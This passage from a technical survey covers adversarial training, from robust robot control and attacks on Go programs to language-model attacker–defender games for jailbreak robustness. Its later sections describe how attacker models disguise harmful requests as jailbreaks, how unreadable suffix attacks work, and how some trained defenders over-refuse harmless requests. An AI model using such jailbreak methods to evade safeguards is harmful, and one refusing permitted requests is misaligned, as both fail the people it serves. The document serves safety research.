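$$n>\frac{\log A}{2e^2}$$

networks from its equilibrium distribution and then picks among them with equal probability, there is a positive chance that its expected loss is within $e$ of the equilibrium value against every attack at once. (This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each attack.) For a million attacks and an error of 0.1, 691 networks are enough, and the size of the networks does not matter. For the mixtures of two to four networks that Meunier and colleagues trained, the same formula guarantees nothing.

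Memory is the other limit during training. Wang and Chizat note that averaging over time multiplies the number of stored networks by the number of steps. Kim and colleagues avoid this in the lifted game, where the gradient depends on the past only through the average distribution. Each player keeps a second list of $N$ networks to represent that average and, at step $k$, replaces a share of about $2/(k+1)$ of it with current ones. This works well with 1,000 tiny particles, but with ten large networks their rule rounds the number of replacements down to zero after step 19, so the average would stop changing unless the algorithm replaced networks at random.

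Using a mixture takes less computation than training it, because each input passes through only the network the defender has drawn. But all the networks must remain available. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 691 copies would need about 11 terabytes.

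## Adversarial policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model acts repeatedly in an environment and learns from the rewards it receives. At each time step $t$ it observes a state $s_t$, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(a\,|\,s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards, weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 so that later rewards count less. The model maximises the return, so the loss is minus the return.

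The adversary has a policy of its own, $q(b\,|\,s)$, and also acts at every step. In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, the next state and the reward depend on both actions, and the adversary receives minus the model's reward:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_q\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,q}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big].$$

A push that does no harm by itself may leave a robot badly placed for the next push, so the adversary has to plan ahead.

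### A second policy that pushes the robot

In 2017 Pinto and colleagues proposed robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which the adversary applies forces to a simulated robot while the model learns to make it walk, hop or balance. The model trains for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against a fixed model, and the cycle repeats. The designer decides where the forces act, for instance on the feet, so the adversary can have abilities that the model lacks.

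RARL often fails to settle on a good policy. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, cite work from 2020 that found it unstable even for linear systems with quadratic costs, among the simplest problems in control. They also observed a failure specific to learning from rewards. In one of their tasks, the model must swing up a pole and gets a reward only when the pole is nearly upright. A strong adversary can easily prevent that, which leaves the model with no reward to learn from.

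### Equilibria between players who make mistakes

Reddi and colleagues give both players a bonus for the entropy $H$ of their policies:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_q\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,q}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]+\alpha_\pi H(\pi)-\alpha H(q).$$

As in the image attacks of Dong and colleagues, the entropy bonus acts as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, so $\alpha$ is the adversary's multiplier $\lambda$. The adversary's best response is again a tilt:

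$$q^*(b\,|\,s)\;\propto\;e^{-Q(s,b)/\alpha},$$

where $Q(s,b)$ is the return that the adversary expects if it plays $b$ now and continues with $q^*$, adjusted for its later entropy bonuses. The model's policy has the same form with a plus sign and $\alpha_\pi$.

Two policies that are tilted responses to each other form a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced this concept in 1995 to describe people who usually choose good options but sometimes make mistakes. Players make larger mistakes less often. As both multipliers fall to zero, the mistakes disappear and the players approach a Nash equilibrium. If $\alpha$ instead goes to infinity, the adversary acts at random.

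The earlier game, where the loss is 2 if both players go left, 1 if both go right and 0 otherwise, shows how $\alpha$ affects the model. Suppose only the adversary gets an entropy bonus.

| $\alpha$ | Model goes left | Adversary goes left | Model's worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10% | 33% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 33% | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 33% | 0.69 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |

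Against a random adversary, the model always goes right. This policy is easy to learn, but an adversary that notices the pattern can cause a loss of 1 every time. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the model's policy more robust but harder to learn, because the model has to randomise between its options in exactly the right proportions.

In games with many steps, small penalties add up. If the model and the environment stay the same, the KL divergence between two distributions over whole trajectories is the expected sum of the adversary's divergences at each step. An adversary with a divergence of 0.01 at each step reaches a total of 5 over 500 steps. If it controlled all the randomness, that would be enough to raise an outcome's probability from 0.7% to 100%.

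### QARL, an adversary that starts out random

Reddi and colleagues' algorithm, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), starts with a high $\alpha$ and lowers it as the model improves. Both players learn with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that already includes an entropy bonus. The adversary's network takes $\alpha$ as an input, so one network can play at many levels of randomness.

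QARL does not use a single value of $\alpha$ at a time. It draws several values from a gamma distribution $p_\omega$, trains the adversary at each of them, then trains the model at each of them. Afterwards it updates the distribution's parameters $\omega$ by solving

$$\min_\omega\;\mathrm{KL}(p_\omega\,\|\,p_{\text{target}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim p_\omega}[\text{return}]\ge\xi,\quad\mathrm{KL}(p_\omega\,\|\,p_{\omega'})\le0.5.$$

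The target distribution has a mean of 0.001, so the objective pulls $\alpha$ towards zero. The first constraint stops this if the model's return would fall below a threshold $\xi$, and the second limits the change from the previous distribution $p_{\omega'}$. QARL predicts the return at a new $\omega$ by reweighting the estimated returns of recent trials with the ratio $p_\omega(\alpha)/p_{\omega'}(\alpha)$. The KL terms control only how quickly the adversary's multiplier changes and do not restrain the adversary directly.

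For a hopping robot, Reddi and colleagues set $\xi$ to 5, a return so low that anything below it means the policy has collapsed. During training, $\alpha$ fell while the return was above this threshold, and rose or stayed level when the return dropped below it. If the second constraint is too tight, the adversary is still too random when training ends, and if it is too loose, the adversary changes faster than the model can adapt. With this constraint set to 0.5, the schedule needs at least about 13 updates to reach its target.

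Reddi and colleagues describe the initial adversary as completely irrational, with $\alpha$ going to infinity, but in their settings $\alpha$ starts at a mean of 0.05. At that value, the adversary is 2.7 times as likely to choose one action over another if it lowers the return by 0.05 more. Whether this makes the adversary nearly random depends on how much a single action can change the return, which differs between tasks.

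### How QARL performed

The tests covered 15 control problems in the MuJoCo simulator, with ten random seeds each. After training, Reddi and colleagues froze each model and trained a new adversary against it, which is a much better test than reusing the adversary from training. In a separate test without an adversary, they changed physical properties such as mass and friction. The table gives the average change in return compared with SAC trained without an adversary.

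| Training method | Against a new adversary | Under changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin training | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force limit that rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force limit that rises automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Models trained with the first four methods withstood a new adversary less well than models with no adversarial training. QARL improved on ordinary training by only 4% in this test. Its large gain came when the physics changed and there was no adversary.

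The fourth row is the most informative comparison because it uses QARL's scheduling method to control the strength of the adversary's pushes instead of their randomness. That adversary starts with small, well-aimed pushes, while QARL's starts with pushes that can be full strength but are badly aimed. Strong random pushes alone might make a policy robust to a heavier robot, and Reddi and colleagues did not test an adversary that stays random throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the 48.7% comes from the game. The second and third rows are also less fair comparisons than they look, because their training adversaries interfered with the model's own actions, while the test adversary pushed on the robot's body.

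QARL's clearest success was in a maze where a four-legged robot must cross a windy area to reach a goal. RARL learned a policy that did not solve the task. The QARL robot learned to anchor one leg on the ground while moving with the others, and it withstood wind four times as strong as in training.

### A KL penalty on the model is also an adversary

Many reinforcement-learning methods put the KL penalty on the model instead of the adversary, subtracting $\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ from the model's expected reward, where $\pi_0$ is a reference policy. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model trained this way is already playing against an adversary that lowers the reward of each action by some amount $\Delta r(a)$.

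Take a single decision with reward $r(a)$, and let the adversary choose any reductions that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta\,\Delta r(a)}\big]\le1.$$

The formula for the KL adversary's best payoff says that $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\beta\,\Delta r]\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta\Delta r}]$ for every policy $\pi$. Under the constraint, the last term is at most zero. Dividing by $\beta$ and subtracting from the expected reward gives

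$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

So the penalised objective is a guaranteed minimum for the expected reward after any allowed change. The adversary can reach this minimum with

$$\Delta r(a)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

This choice satisfies the constraint exactly, since $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\pi/\pi_0]=1$, and the expected reduction equals the KL penalty. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as maximising the worst-case reward over these changes.

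Brekelmans and colleagues use an example with two actions whose rewards are 1.1 and 0.8. If $\pi_0$ is a fair coin and $\beta=1$, the best policy picks the first action 57% of the time. The adversary lowers the first reward by 0.14 and raises the second by 0.16. Both are then 0.96, so the model is indifferent between the actions, as players at a mixed equilibrium always are. At $\beta=10$ the penalty is weaker, the model picks the first action 95% of the time, and the adversary lowers that action's reward by only 0.06.

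In a task with many steps, the worst-case adversary changes the rewards by the same rule in every state. Brekelmans and colleagues trained a model on a grid where it gets 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the model is next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

The constraint rules out many changes that a defender might worry about. In the two-action example at $\beta=1$:

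- Lowering both rewards by any amount violates it.
- So does lowering the first reward and leaving the second alone.
- A cut of 0.3 in the first reward is allowed only if the second rises by at least 0.43.
- A cut of 0.7 is never allowed, however much the second reward rises, because the limit is $\log2\approx0.69$.

The derivation also covers only changes to the reward, so it gives no guarantee if someone pushes the robot or alters its camera image. The lower bound falls as the penalty gets stronger, so a model can be robust to larger changes partly because it gets less reward even before any change.

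If $\pi_0$ is uniform, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus gives the same policy but a misleading guarantee. The two objectives differ by a constant, which changes the constraint to $\sum_a e^{\beta\Delta r(a)}\le1$. Each term must then be at most 1, so no reward can fall, and the policy appears robust only to increases in reward. Earlier authors drew odd conclusions from this, such as that more regularisation can make a policy less robust.

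### Attacks on what the model sees

An adversary can also change the model's observations without changing the environment. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) illustrate why defending against this requires planning. A traveller can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. A policy that only reacts smoothly to small changes in its input would not learn to take the wider bridge in fog.

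Their adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\tilde s$. With a KL penalty, its best response is

$$q^*(\tilde s\,|\,s)\;\propto\;p_0(\tilde s\,|\,s)\;e^{-V(s,\tilde s)/\alpha},$$

where $V(s,\tilde s)$ is the value of being in $s$ and acting as if in $\tilde s$. The reference distribution is uniform over a small region around $s$, which the adversary therefore cannot leave.

This formula greatly reduces the amount of training needed. Earlier methods also trained the observation adversary by reinforcement learning, which roughly doubled the number of steps in the environment. Here, the adversary can compute $V(s,\tilde s)$ from the model's own network, which already estimates how good each action is in the true state. A small adversary network then learns to imitate the tilted distribution without any extra steps in the environment. A second version skips this network and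 mixes uniform noise with a worst-case observation found by projected gradient descent.

Nakanishi and colleagues tested their models under up to eight attacks, including adversaries trained specifically against each model. The table shows the lowest average return under any attack, for the model with the median result among the random seeds. All the methods are variants of SAC. The smoothness penalty discourages the policy from changing when its input changes slightly.

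| Task | No defence | Smoothness penalty | Separately trained adversary | Tilted adversary | Noise and worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −51 | 2,026 | 1,823 | 3,584 | 4,647 |
| Hopper | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,198 | 2,986 | 3,212 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 5,180 | 1,343 | 4,981 | 3,442 |
| Ant | −1,953 | 68 | −354 | 2,757 | 1,487 |

Training against the tilted adversary beat training against the separately trained one on three of the four tasks and took far fewer steps, for example one million instead of six million on HalfCheetah. It is less clear how much of this is due to the adversary, because on every task except Walker2d the training also included the smoothness penalty. On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty alone did slightly better, and on Hopper, an undefended model did just as well. The evidence for the method comes mainly from HalfCheetah and Ant, where adding the tilted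 adversary to the smoothness penalty improved results a great deal.

Training for robustness lowered the return without an attack from 10,985 to 5,881 on HalfCheetah, but did not lower it on Ant. However, when Nakanishi and colleagues collected all the training data for Ant under attack, the model became too pessimistic and training failed. An equal mix of attacked and normal observations generally worked well.

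### Traffic that stays close to normal

In driving, the reference distribution carries more information. The adversary in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* controls the other vehicles, and its reference is a learned model of how real traffic moves. The tilt therefore favours manoeuvres that real drivers could plausibly make and that the driving policy handles badly. Because the adversary targets the whole return, it also finds failures other than crashes, such as stalling at a junction.

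The method, ADV-0, approximates the tilted distribution in two ways. First, the traffic network proposes several trajectories, and ADV-0 samples one with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{return}/\alpha}$. Simulating the model's reaction to each proposal would take too long, so ADV-0 estimates the return by overlaying the proposal on the model's recent paths. In a test with 12,800 full simulations, this shortcut ranked pairs of trajectories correctly 80% of the time. Second, ADV-0 trains the traffic network to prefer the more harmful trajectory in each pair, with a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy. The adversary can then keep finding the model's weaknesses as they become rarer in normal traffic.

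In tests on five sets of simulated scenarios, averaged over six learning algorithms, models trained with ADV-0 crashed in 24.0% of cases, compared with 32.0% for models trained only on recorded traffic. With a frozen traffic network and only the first step, the rate was 25.8%, so most of the benefit came from tilting normal traffic rather than from training the adversary further.

A comparison with a rule-based attacker that has no model of normal traffic supports the KL penalty more directly. This attacker made a trained driving model crash in 70% of scenarios, compared with 41% for ADV-0. But models trained against it crashed in 28.7% of the test cases, and even on the rule-based attacker's own scenarios they crashed more often than models trained with ADV-0 (27.9% compared with 21.7%). An $\alpha$ of 0.1 worked best. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the adversary overwhelmed the model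 early in training, and when $\alpha$ was 5, the adversary was little better than random traffic.

The accompanying theorem adds little to this evidence. It says that the return in real traffic is at least the return under attack minus

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value and KL the adversary's average divergence from the traffic network. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, the factor in front of $V_{\max}$ is 140. The bound therefore says nothing useful once the divergence exceeds about 0.00005, which is far too little for an effective attack.

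### Go programs that lose to bad players

Adversaries trained to defeat a policy have found different kinds of weaknesses from those that wind, sensor noise and traffic expose. In 2019 Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated humanoids that had learned by self-play (playing against copies of themselves). The adversaries won with odd but simple behaviour. These humanoids were below human level, so more capable agents might have withstood such attacks.

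Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. After training with 14% of KataGo's training computation, it won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it loses to human amateurs.

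The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically over 99% for most of the game and drops only a move or so before the capture. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

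KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. This soon stopped the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved program and two other defences. One defence repeated the cycle of attack and defence nine times, and the other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer.

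| Defence | New adversary's method | Positions examined per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
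| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo already plays at a superhuman level when it searches 64 positions per move. The adversary in the first row makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating the board then stops KataGo from taking a stone back. Training this adversary took 6% of the computation used to train KataGo, and training the one in the fifth row took less than 5%.

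The defences did help, as the separate adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the defended program examined 4,096 positions per move. Defending against any *fixed* attack also took relatively little computation, as the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences over the nine rounds. But each defence covered the variants the program had seen and not the general idea, which a human beginner can learn from a short explanation.

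### What a KL limit would have excluded

Suppose the Go adversaries had been trained with a KL penalty for departing from the play of strong humans. If an adversary makes 120 moves in a game, and the reference gives each a probability of 2%, its divergence is $120\log50\approx470$. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, this attack is worthwhile only when the penalty's multiplier is below about 0.002. At higher values the adversary would play more normally and lose, and the program would appear safe in training. An attack that needs only ten such moves has a divergence of 39 and is worthwhile below 0.026. The penalty thus excludes attacks according to how unusual they are, and an attack's danger affects the objective only through the payoff.

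These numbers are only illustrative, but a limit strict enough to keep the adversary's play normal would clearly have prevented it from finding the ring attack. That would be acceptable for traffic, where little training is needed against manoeuvres that no driver makes, but it would defeat the purpose in Go, where a real opponent may make any legal move and human players have copied the attack.

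A uniform reference over legal moves, as in QARL, avoids this bias. With about 250 legal moves, choosing any one move with certainty has a divergence of $\log250\approx5.5$, whether the move is good or bad. But over 120 moves the total is more than 660, so the adversary can carry out a long plan only if the multiplier is very small. QARL's falling $\alpha$ would suit such a game better than a fixed one.

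Removing the KL penalty is not enough to produce varied attacks either. The adversaries in the nine rounds were trained without a KL penalty, but each started from the previous round's network, and all nine attacked rings. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from a much earlier network that had not yet specialised in rings. Staying close to the previous network had limited the variety of attacks much as a KL penalty would, and they name lack of diversity in training as one of the main gaps in current defences.

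One method that Tseng and colleagues suggest for Go comes from DeepNash, a program that learned the board game Stratego. DeepNash solves a game with a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. The penalty steadies each stage of training, but because the reference changes, the players can move as far from their starting point as the game requires over many stages. Tseng and colleagues did not test the method on Go.

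## Language models trained as attacker and defender

Many chatbots refuse a harmful request when a user states it plainly but answer it when the user disguises it. WARDEN reweights a fixed list of harmful prompts, so it cannot train a model against a disguise that nobody has written yet. A language model acting as the adversary can write new disguises.

Each round of the game has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a seed request $s$, either harmful or harmless, and rewrites it as a prompt $x$.
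2. The defender sees only $x$ and writes an answer $y$.
3. A judge, usually a third language model, scores the result.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker, the defender or both.

Harmless seeds are necessary because a defender trained only on harmful requests could win by refusing everything. When the seed is harmless, the attacker tries to provoke a refusal.

Each player maximises its own reward minus a KL penalty:

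$$\max_q\;\mathbb{E}[R_A]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0),\qquad \max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R_D]-\lambda_D\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $q(x\,|\,s)$ is the attacker's distribution over prompts, $\pi(y\,|\,x)$ is the defender's distribution over answers, and $p_0$ and $\pi_0$ are the attacker and defender before the game. The defender's penalty helps it keep its general abilities. The attacker's best response is the usual exponential tilt, $q^*(x|s)\propto p_0(x|s)\,e^{\bar R_A(s,x)/\lambda}$, where $\bar R_A$ is the attacker's average reward over the defender's answers.

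### Readable attacks

The KL penalty keeps the attacker close to the language model it was before attacker training. That model mostly writes readable text, so the attacker's prompts stay readable. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* includes the penalty because readable text is a small part of the space of all strings, which makes the search tractable. The attacker learns from the prompts it writes, and random strings would almost never earn a reward.

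The same penalty hides some failures. Suppose an attack needs a suffix of 20 unreadable tokens, and the reference model would write each of them with a probability of one in 100,000. The whole suffix has a reference probability of about $e^{-230}$. If success raises the attacker's reward by 2, the tilt multiplies that probability by $e^{20}$ at $\lambda=0.1$ and by $e^{200}$ at $\lambda=0.01$. In both cases the attacker would almost never use the suffix, even if it worked every time.

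### Self-RedTeam and its theorem

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a single network for both roles, with different instructions for each. Their method, Self-RedTeam, lets each role reason in private before it writes. A classifier judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The two roles get opposite rewards based on these labels. Both also get a smaller reward for using the right format, and the attacker gets one for preserving the intent of the seed prompt. Because one network receives opposing rewards, the algorithm normalises them separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found critical.

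Their theorem concerns an idealised version in which an unsafe answer gives the defender −1, a safe answer gives at least 0, and a refusal gives 0. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe. To prove this, suppose the defender answered some prompt $x_0$ unsafely. An attacker that always sent $x_0$ would give the defender −1, so the defender's equilibrium reward could be at most −1. But the defender could raise its reward to 0 by refusing every prompt, which contradicts the equilibrium.

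Unlike this game, the real training objective includes format and intent terms. Liu and colleagues interpret these terms as limits on the allowed strategies and conclude that the theorem still applies unchanged. However, the limits require an attacker that can still write harmless prompts and a defender that does not refuse harmless prompts, which excludes both strategies that the proof relies on. Treating harmful and harmless seeds separately would probably repair the proof, but the defender would then need to tell them apart.

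*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) instead strengthens the equilibrium concept. It uses a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender plays a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe refusal is always available, the defender then never gives an unsafe answer. This follows almost directly from the definition. The hard part is reaching such an equilibrium, because the defender learns only from prompts it receives in training.

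### Rare prompts under a KL penalty

The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty, and its proof needs an attacker that can switch entirely to one failing prompt. Suppose the reference attacker writes that prompt with a probability of $10^{-12}$, success raises the reward by 2, and $\lambda=0.1$. Always sending the prompt incurs a penalty of $0.1\times\log10^{12}\approx2.8$, which is more than the gain. The best response sends it with a probability of only

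$$10^{-12}\times e^{2/0.1}\approx0.0005.$$

Repairing the failure would then reduce the defender's average loss by about 0.001 per request. If the repair also made the defender wrongly refuse one more in every 1,000 ordinary requests, at a loss of 2 each, it would add 0.002. The defender would do better not to repair the failure, and neither player could gain by changing its strategy.

This requires that repairing one failure also changes the defender's answers to other prompts. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* shows that a defender that can choose its answer to each prompt independently has a separate optimisation problem for each prompt. Such a defender would repair every failure that occurs with positive probability, however rare. Real networks cannot change their answer to one prompt without affecting others, and they train on a finite number of prompts.

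The result is very sensitive to $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.05$, the same prompt would get more than 99.999% of the attacker's probability. Self-RedTeam uses a coefficient of 0.01, so with the same reward range its ideal attacker would almost certainly write the prompt. A real attacker has to write the prompt before it can earn a reward for it, and an untrained attacker would have a chance of about one in 16 million of writing it in 64,000 attempts. Training can lead the attacker to the prompt only if similar, more likely prompts already earn some reward and reinforcing them makes this prompt more likely too.

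The relevant probability is also that of a whole family of attacks. Any particular paragraph is extremely improbable, but a common type of disguise may account for several percent of the reference model's output.

### Why AdvGame is not zero-sum

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, a paper from researchers at Meta, describes a method called AdvGame. It uses separate networks for the attacker and the defender, on the grounds that a network able to write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender. It also does not use a zero-sum reward. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Eliciting gibberish is easier than eliciting harmful instructions, and it teaches the defender little about real attacks.

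On a harmful seed, AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker for a compliant answer and the defender for a safe, related one. On a harmless seed, the rewards are swapped. Gibberish helps neither player. The reasoning is similar to the earlier objection to cross-entropy, because in both cases the adversary can raise the defender's loss without causing the failure that matters.

It is less clear how far the gibberish argument applies to Self-RedTeam. Its classifier would presumably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. The defender would then win outright on a harmless seed, and on a harmful seed it would win one part of the reward and lose the other. The argument is plausible but untested, because the published ablations of AdvGame do not include a run where the only change is a zero-sum attacker.

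The judge in AdvGame compares two results and picks the better one, because language models make such comparisons more reliably than they assign scores. Training on comparisons relies on the formula for the tilted distribution. For the defender's best response, $\lambda_D\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$ equals the reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the expressions for two answers removes the constant:

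$$R_D(y_1)-R_D(y_2)=\lambda_D\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)\,\pi_0(y_2|x)}{\pi_0(y_1|x)\,\pi^*(y_2|x)}.$$

If the judge prefers $y_1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(R_D(y_1)-R_D(y_2))})$, the defender can learn directly from the judge's choices through direct preference optimisation (DPO), without computing a reward or the normalising constant. The attacker learns in the same way from pairs of prompts, and a separate check rejects prompts that change the intent of the seed. Both multipliers are 0.1.

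AdvGame generates prompts and answers during training using a moving average of each network's recent parameters. The averages change more slowly than the networks, so neither player has to adapt to every update of the other.

This game has exactly one equilibrium if the defender knows the seed, because its best answer to a prompt then does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. In practice, the defender sees only the prompt, and a question about how burglars open a lock could come from a harmful or a harmless seed. If most such questions come from harmful seeds, the defender should refuse, and the attacker then gains by sending more from harmless seeds. For ambiguous prompts, the players can therefore keep adjusting to each other, much as in the left-right game.

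### Results, and what produced them

The table gives results from the AdvGame experiments in percent. Every column except the last gives attack success rates. The WildJailbreak, DAN and HarmBench columns use fixed sets of disguised harmful requests. TAP uses another language model to search for readable attacks on each defender, while GCG searches for unreadable suffixes using the defender's gradients. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests that the model answered.

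| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | TAP | GCG | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 94.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 72.8 |
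| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 69.9 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame is far more robust than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks but no better against unreadable suffixes, which succeed 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. This fits the attacker's KL penalty, which keeps its attacks readable during training. Training on readable attacks still gave some protection against unreadable suffixes, which succeeded 61.6% of the time against the undefended model. The paper leaves unreadable attacks to filters that detect improbable text.

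AdvGame and Self-RedTeam both made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more than a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The AdvGame paper attributes this to the Llama attacker, which it considers too weak to write varied harmless prompts that look harmful. Without such prompts, the defender does not learn when to stop refusing. The similar result under Self-RedTeam supports this explanation, but the paper did not test whether adding such prompts from another source would help. AdvGame's defender did answer slightly more of the requests in XSTest, which are harmless but contain alarming words. Over-refusal can also make a defence look better than it is. A version of AdvGame trained on scores cut GCG's success rate against Llama to 9.4%, but it answered only 45.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests.

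Removing one component of AdvGame at a time shows how much each contributes on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker frozen after learning the format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge gives scores instead of comparisons | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of parameters | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| Scores and GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

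Freezing the attacker worsened the results least, so most of the improvement over the original model does not require an attacker that adapts. But adaptation halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak. Without averaging, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, which suggests that stable training matters more than the precise form of the game.

Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from adaptation in their own experiments. On Qwen2.5-14B, training against fixed attacks reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 74% to 51%, and self-play reduced it to 37%. On DAN, the two did equally well. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. When the defender was fixed, 86% of the attacks used the same tactic, but under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

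### Co-training with GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It divides each score's deviation from this average by the group's standard deviation. GRPO was unstable in the AdvGame experiments. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) made it work in *Learning to Attack and Defend* with a staged method called AdvGRPO.

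In the first stage, only the attacker trains, against a frozen GPT-4.1. In the second, it trains against an initially untrained defender, and the two alternate every ten training steps for up to 500 steps. Half of the requests the defender receives are harmful and half are harmless. If both players start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The attacker then gets too little reward to learn from.

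A judge scores several qualities on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack score is

$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200},$$

where $a$, $c$ and $d$ are ratings out of ten for how well the answer fits the harmful request, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. The defender receives 1 minus this score on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on harmless ones. The attacker also gets a score for the quality of its prompt. AdvGRPO normalises each kind of score separately before adding them, so that scores with little variation still count.

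The KL coefficients are 0.1 for the attacker and 0.05 for the defender, but they are not directly comparable with AdvGame's. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in a group, so the effective multiplier is roughly the coefficient times that standard deviation. If the scores differ only slightly, the same coefficient restrains the attacker much less.

Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the results for AdvGame from its paper. Their measurements of the original Qwen2.5-7B differ greatly from those in the AdvGame paper, so each method needs its own baseline. The table gives attack success rates and, in the last column, the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

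| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, AdvGame paper | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 82.4 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| Original, AdvGRPO paper | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, attacker with 7 billion parameters | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, attacker with 14 billion parameters | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 93.6 |

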